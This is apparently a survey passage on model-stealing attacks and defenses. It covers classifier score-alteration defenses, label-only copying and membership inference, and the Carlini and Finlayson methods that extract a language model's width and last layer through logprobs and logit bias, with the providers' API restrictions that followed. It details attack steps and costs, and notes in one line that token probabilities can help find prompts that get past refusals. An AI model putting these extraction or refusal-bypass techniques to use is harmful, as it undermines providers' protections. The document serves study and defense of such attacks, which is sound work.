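A provider can alter answers only for queries that look suspicious. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) proposes using a detector to find images unlike the training data and mixing in answers from a second network trained to be wrong. Mazeika and colleagues tested this defense at a setting that lowered the protected model's accuracy by one point. On CUB200, when the attacker sent unrelated photographs, it worked better than GRAD², holding the copy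 to 35.3% accuracy compared with 42.1%. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker sent similar photographs, the copy reached 89.6%, close to its accuracy with no defense. Customers who send unusual images would also get the misinformation.

### The same alteration every time

*ADS-C*, the 2026 defense by Ullah and Khojasteh that always returns the same answer for the same input, also leaves every predicted label unchanged. It adapts antidistillation sampling, a 2025 method for language models, to classifiers. The provider trains a small proxy network and makes two copies of it, shifted slightly in opposite directions along a gradient. For each image, comparing the two copies gives a penalty $\Delta_k$ for each class, which estimates how much worse a student model would perform if it gave class $k$ slightly more probability. The service adds a multiple of these penalties to the logits.

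A fixed multiple would change many labels. On CIFAR-100, a multiple of 0.5 cost the provider 12.2 points of accuracy and the copy only 5.9. The penalties take no account of how narrowly the top class leads, so they flip the closest cases first. ADS-C therefore sets a separate limit for each image. If the top class $t$ leads class $j$ by $z_t-z_j$ in logits, the largest safe multiple is

$$\lambda(x)=\min_{j:\,\Delta_j>\Delta_t}\frac{z_t-z_j-m}{\Delta_j-\Delta_t},$$

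where $m=0.05$ is a small lead that the top class always keeps. The service uses this multiple or the one the provider asked for, whichever is smaller. If the lead is already below $m$, it adds nothing.

Suppose the logits are 9 for cat, 4 for fox and 1 for dog, with penalties of 0, 2 and 10. The fox logit limits the multiple to 2.475, and the dog logit limits it to 0.795. If the requested multiple is 3, the service uses the lower limit, 0.795, and the logits become 9, 5.59 and 8.95. The returned scores are 50.4% for cat, 1.7% for fox and 47.9% for dog. Without the defense, cat would score 99.3%.

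With a requested multiple of 3, the accuracy of copies trained on the scores fell from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100, from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Without the separate limits, the same damage to the copies would have lowered the provider's own accuracy by 22 to 33 points.

Ullah and Khojasteh say the cost to users is "exactly zero", which is true only for customers who read nothing but the label. They acknowledge that the defense makes answers less useful to customers who use the full list of scores. In their measurements, the limit applies to more than 80% of images on both CIFAR sets at multiples above about 2. In each of those answers, the top class leads by at most 0.05 in logits, so its score can't exceed about 51%. A customer who sends uncertain cases to a person would therefore send nearly all cases.

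Ullah and Khojasteh rely on the fixed answers to stop repeated queries, but they did not test that attack. Querying near-copies of an image, which defeats noise computed from a secret key, probably doesn't help much against ADS-C. Its penalties come from neural networks, whose outputs usually change little when an image changes slightly, so the answers to all the near-copies should be altered in almost the same way. An attacker might instead train a model to undo the alteration, as Lee and colleagues tried against the reverse sigmoid. Ullah and Khojasteh think the hidden proxy makes this hard, but they leave the analysis to future work.

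Other recent defenses change the model as well as its answers. Misleader, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, serves an ensemble of specially trained models. Ullah and Khojasteh classify it as a defense that needs retraining and the original training data.

### Copying from labels alone

An attacker can discard a service's scores, however they were altered, and train on the labels. The next table compares copies of the same models trained on true scores, on altered scores, and on labels alone.

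| Source and measure | Images | True scores | Altered scores | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, agreement with the original | CIFAR-10 | 82% | 40% | 78% |
| *ADS-C*, accuracy | CIFAR-10 | 81.4% | 51.8% | 81.6% |
| *ADS-C*, accuracy | CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 30.0% | 47.0% |

A defense that leaves every label unchanged can remove only the advantage that scores have over labels, because an informed attacker will use whichever works better. Here that advantage is at most four points, so nearly all of the damage in the "altered scores" column falls on attackers who still use the scores. Orekondy and colleagues found the same with a variant of Prediction Poisoning that keeps every label. Training on the labels recovered up to the full accuracy of a copy made without the defense.

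Returning only labels hinders model copying much less than it hinders building an adversarial example, because a copier sends a different image each time and each label is a new training example. It hinders copying more when classes are hard to tell apart. In tests by Orekondy and colleagues, returning only labels lowered the copy's accuracy by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 23.4 points on the 200 bird species. The effect is also larger when the attacker has few images. On CIFAR-10, a label-only attacker needed 19,200 queries to match an attacker who received true scores for 4,800. On MNIST, 19,200 images with labels gave 96% agreement with the original model, while 300 with scores gave 97%.

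The advantage of scores also depends on how informative they are. The CIFAR-10 model behind ADS-C gave its top class a probability above 99.999% on at least half the images, so its scores contained little more than the label. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened the CIFAR-100 model's scores by dividing its logits by 4, with no other alteration, the copy gained 4.7 points of accuracy. Softening is also the usual way to calibrate an overconfident model, so a provider who calibrates scores for customers may make the model easier to copy.

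A service can hurt a label-only copier only by returning wrong labels. Ullah and Khojasteh tried this by lifting the limit for a fixed random tenth of images, so that the same image always got the same answer. The label-only copy lost 8.5 points of accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the provider lost 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 on CIFAR-100. This tradeoff is only slightly better than that of running a less accurate model.

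In the original test, full Prediction Poisoning, which may change labels, still left a label-only copy nine points less accurate than it was without the defense. GRAD² also increased the errors of label-only copies in most settings, but at its strongest settings they kept their accuracy better than copies trained on scores. The attackers in these tests replaced the scores with the top label. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), an attack designed for label-only services, reports evading both Prediction Poisoning and Adaptive Misinformation on CIFAR-10.

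### Membership inference

Label-only attacks also broke membership inference defenses that mask confidence scores. Models tend to be more confident on records they trained on than on new ones, so early attacks looked for unusually high scores. MemGuard, a 2019 defense by Jia and colleagues, keeps the label but adds noise to the scores so that training records and new ones look alike to the attacker's test. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2021), Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues measured confidence without scores. Training records tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so the attacker can shift or rotate an image and count how often its label stays the same, or use a label-only attack such as HopSkipJump to find the distance to the boundary. These attacks did about as well as those that read the scores. Only strong regularization, which discourages a model from memorizing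 examples, and differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, stopped every attack.

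## Language-model services that restricted token probabilities

Most of the defenses described so far exist only in research papers. But in early 2024, Google and OpenAI restricted what their commercial language models returned, after researchers had used the outputs to copy a model's last layer.

### Token probabilities and the logit bias

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it works like a classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 for GPT-4.

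Services usually report the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called the log-probability or logprob. A token with a probability of 90% has a logprob of −0.105, and one with a probability of 1% has a logprob of −4.6. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains that a customer could request the logprob of each token the model wrote, plus those of up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI later raised the limit to 20.

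The logit bias lets the customer change the model's token probabilities. The customer chooses up to 300 tokens and a number between −100 and 100 for each, and the service adds these numbers to the logits before the softmax. A bias of −100 practically bans a token, and a bias of 100 practically forces it.

Developers use logprobs as confidence scores. For example, a system that labels messages "refund" or "complaint" can send the ones it is unsure about to a person. Researchers use logprobs to score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Developers use logit bias to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, block unwanted words, or imitate the effect of further training.

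### Why the answers reveal the model's width

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used the two settings together to attack the last layer. Just before it chooses a token, the model holds a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden state $g(p)$, which depends on the prompt $p$. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ to get one logit for each of the $l$ tokens:

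$$z = W\,g(p), \qquad W \text{ has } l \text{ rows and } h \text{ columns.}$$

The model's width, $h$, is much smaller than its vocabulary size, $l$. In the LLaMA models, for example, $h$ is between 4,096 and 8,192 and $l$ is 32,000. Every answer therefore lies in an $h$-dimensional part of the $l$-dimensional space of possible answers.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and four tokens, and a hidden state $(a,b)$ gives the logits $a$, $b$, $a+b$ and $a-b$. One prompt gives the logits (1, 2, 3, −1) and another gives (3, 1, 4, 2). A third gives (5, 5, 10, 0), which is twice the first answer plus the second. Every other answer is also a weighted sum of the first two, so the attacker can infer that the width is 2.

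For a real model, the attacker collects more than $h$ answers and counts the independent directions among them. Rounding errors inside the model add slight variation in extra directions, so the attacker computes the singular values, which measure how far the answers extend in each direction, and looks for the sharpest drop. Carlini and colleagues found the width $h$ to within one for five of six open models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because the model's hidden states vary in only 757 directions at its default numerical precision.

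Carlini and colleagues prove that an attacker can also use the same answers to learn the last layer's weight matrix $W$, but only up to an unknown $h\times h$ matrix that mixes its columns. For example, if the network doubled every number in its hidden state and the last layer halved every weight, no answer would change.

### From five log-probabilities to all the logits

The attack needs the logits of more than $h$ tokens for each prompt, but the API returned at most five logprobs. The attacker can use the bias to bring other tokens into the top five. Let $R$ be the token that the model ranks first. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to token $i$ and reads both logprobs, $y_R$ and $y_i$. As with image classifiers, the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the logits, which here includes the bias:

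$$z_R - z_i = y_R - y_i + B.$$

Carlini and colleagues print the formula with $-B$, but their definitions give $+B$. For example, if $R$ has a logit of 12 and $i$ has a logit of 3, a bias of $B = 20$ raises $i$ to 23. The service then returns logprobs of about −11 for $R$ and 0 for $i$, and $-11 - 0 + 20$ gives the true logit gap of 9.

$R$ takes the fifth place, so each query reveals the logits of only four tokens this way, and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. To save money, the researchers also made the model repeat one token many times and read four new logits at each repetition. Finding only the width takes fewer queries than copying the layer, because a little more than $h$ tokens per prompt are enough.

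OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models and confirmed the widths they found.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

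"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" reports copying the final layer of only two models, ada and babbage. After the copies were aligned with the real weights, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a random matrix. The logprobs from ada and babbage also revealed which of two common normalization methods the models use.

A model's width gives some indication of its total size, but the researchers see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer and no obvious way to extract the next one. The attack relies on the last layer being linear, and the rest of the network is not linear. The exact copying of logistic regressions in 2016 also relied on linearity.

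### The parallel finding

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently discovered the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). In February 2024 they collected almost 6,000 full answers from gpt-3.5-turbo for under $1,000. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They nevertheless estimated a width of 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted answers would account for the difference. OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the widths of its gpt-3.5 models, so the estimate remains unconfirmed.

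OpenAI's service sometimes returned slightly different logprobs for the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. Finlayson and colleagues assumed that each answer came from one of a few fixed versions of the model. They identified the version by the gap between the logprobs of the top two tokens, which they left unbiased, so they could sort the answers by version instead of averaging them. This used one more of the five places in each answer and, with four versions, raised the number of queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 133,000.

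Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, argued that providers need not change their APIs, because they consider customers' ability to check what a service is running more valuable than the secrecy of the model's width. The space that contains a model's answers works as a signature, since even neighbouring training checkpoints of one small open model had different spaces. A customer who knows the signature can check which model a service is running. If the logits change but the space stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

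### The defenses that the researchers weighed

Carlini and colleagues compared how much the attack depends on each part of the API. The table shows how many queries it takes to recover one logit and how precise the result is.

| What the attacker can use | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and the top five logprobs | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| A bias of 0 or −1 only, and the top logprob | 1.0 | 6.1 |
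| Bias without logprobs, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Bias without logprobs, many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

In the second row, the attacker lowers token $i$'s logit by 1 and measures how much the top token's logprob rises. If token $i$ has a probability of 1%, the rise is 0.0063, from which the attacker can calculate the 1%. Most tokens are far less likely than that, so the rise is lost in rounding error.

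The attacks in the last two rows correspond to the label-only attacks on image classifiers. The attacker raises the bias on a token until the model writes it instead of its first choice. The smallest bias that does this equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. When the attacker biases many tokens at once, each answer rules out many possible logit values, and the best method uses at most twice the minimum possible number of queries.

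Removing logit bias would stop all of these attacks, but customers could no longer use it to constrain output. A block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not raise their probabilities, would also stop the attacks and preserve some of that use. A service could instead forbid using logit bias and logprobs in the same query, which Carlini and colleagues estimate would make the attack about ten times as expensive.

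A provider could limit the number of biased queries per prompt. Hiding any width up to 8,192 would require a limit of about 1,640 queries at five logits each. But the provider would have to track every customer's prompts, and attackers could spread their queries over several accounts.

Changing the model is harder. Inserting a nonlinear step into the last layer would remove the weakness, but for a vocabulary of $l$ tokens the new layer would need more than $l^2$ weights, or over 10 billion when $l$ is 100,000. A smaller change hides the true width by appending random numbers to the hidden state and extra columns to $W$, small enough not to affect the output. In a test where the attacker didn't know about the extra columns, this made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024 instead of 768.

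The researchers also simulated adding noise to the logits that stayed the same each time a prompt was repeated. They measured the error of the recovered layer at several noise levels, but not how much the noise worsened the model's answers for customers. Storing weights at lower precision, which also adds small errors, offered no protection. The attack found the width of LLaMA-7B with the same number of queries at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

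### What Google and OpenAI changed

The researchers notified the providers in December 2023 and waited 90 days. According to their accompanying post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google then changed its API and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited using logprobs and logit bias together. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it did not offer logit bias.

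Developers noticed OpenAI's change at once. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that logit bias still affects which token the model writes but no longer changes the returned logprobs, so an attacker can no longer use it to move a hidden token into the list of top tokens. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, another thread on the forum, OpenAI also masks the probability of any written token that ranks below the top 20, so an attacker can't get a hidden token's logprob by forcing the model to write it.

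The original method fails when the API returns only the top 20 logprobs, because each new prompt gives the attacker at most 20 numbers but adds $h$ unknowns (the hidden state), where $h$ is in the thousands. Ordinary customers still receive exact logprobs for the most likely tokens.

An attacker can still ignore the logprobs and search with logit bias alone. By the tenfold estimate, finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct this way would have cost about $2,000 instead of $200, which a competitor could easily afford. Finlayson and colleagues add that one person could pay for the full set of answers once and publish it. Anyone could then reconstruct a new answer from about 4,100 tokens instead of 100,000.

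The tenfold figure comes from the researchers' comparison of methods, not from an attack on the restricted services. Only the two research groups are known to have used the method, so the case provides no measurement of how the restriction affected real attackers. The restriction also doesn't affect someone who copies a model by training on its written answers, since that doesn't require logprobs.

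The permitted logprobs still leak some information. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues worked out the number format of a model's logits from one API call. Converting logits to logprobs shifts them all by the same amount, so they searched for a shift that turns all 20 logprobs into numbers that a given format can store. In the 16-bit format BF16, for example, logits between 16 and 32 must be multiples of 0.125. They found that GPT-4 used 32-bit logits and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

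### What services return in late 2026

OpenAI has since restricted logprobs further in its newest models. According to its *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model when it was released on September 3, does not support them at all. The next table combines the changelog with users' tests in two forum threads, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* and *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*.

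| OpenAI model | Logprobs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | accepts requests for the top 20 |
| GPT-5 | refused with an error |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning turned off | at least the top 5 |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, reasoning turned off | top token only; server errors for two or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | not supported |

The fourth row describes a fault from around March 2026. OpenAI may have fixed it since, and one user later got 20 logprobs from GPT-5.4. The error message for GPT-5 was "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Reasoning models write a long hidden text before they answer, and the GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 models returned logprobs when users turned this step off. Users can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra.

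The changelog gives no reason for the restriction. Security may be one, since GPT-6 Astra also doesn't let customers change the temperature and top-p settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. Carlini and colleagues had warned that free control of such settings could leak logits. Token probabilities can also help attackers find prompts that get past a model's refusals. Another possible reason is that token probabilities are less informative after hidden reasoning. By the time the model writes a label such as "refund", it has usually settled on that answer, so a probability of 99.9% means it is almost certain to write the word, even if the label is wrong.

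OpenAI still returns some other scores, and in June 2026 it began including those from its moderation model, a classifier for harmful content, with generated text. In October it introduced a Decisions API, which returns answers of a fixed type and can be used for many of the same classification tasks as logprobs. The changelog has no information on whether these answers come with probabilities.

The evidence on Google is older and less complete. Zhang and colleagues obtained logprobs from Gemini 2.0. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Podivin reported an error and learned that Gemini did not yet support logprobs through its OpenAI-compatible interface.

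Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also return reasoning text only in encrypted form (Willison, 2026). A provider could justify this as a way to make copying harder, since the text would be useful for training a copy of the model, but neither Willison's post nor OpenAI's changelog gives that reason.

### What developers and researchers lost

The developer who noticed the March 2024 change had set a bias of 100 on a few tokens so that the top logprobs covered only those tokens. This gave a probability for every allowed label, even unlikely ones. After the change, the API no longer returned a probability for a label outside the model's top tokens. In *Logit_bias not working as expected*, another user attributes the change to researchers who had worked out model parameters this way.

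Developers later complained that logprobs were missing. One asked OpenAI to restore them for GPT-5 or provide another way to score confidence. In the January 2026 thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who used logprobs to measure confidence in labels received an empty list whenever the output had to follow a fixed format, which is how many programs request labels. These individual reports don't show how many customers were affected or whether each case was deliberate or a fault.

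Researchers who monitor services for model changes have also lost a cheap tool. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes a method that sends very short prompts, requests one token of output, and compares the logprobs over time. The method detects very small changes to a model, but only if the service returns logprobs.

A developer without logprobs can still estimate a label's probability by repeating the question and counting how often the label comes back, much as a customer of a label-only image service can. With a reasoning model, the developer also pays for the hidden reasoning each time.
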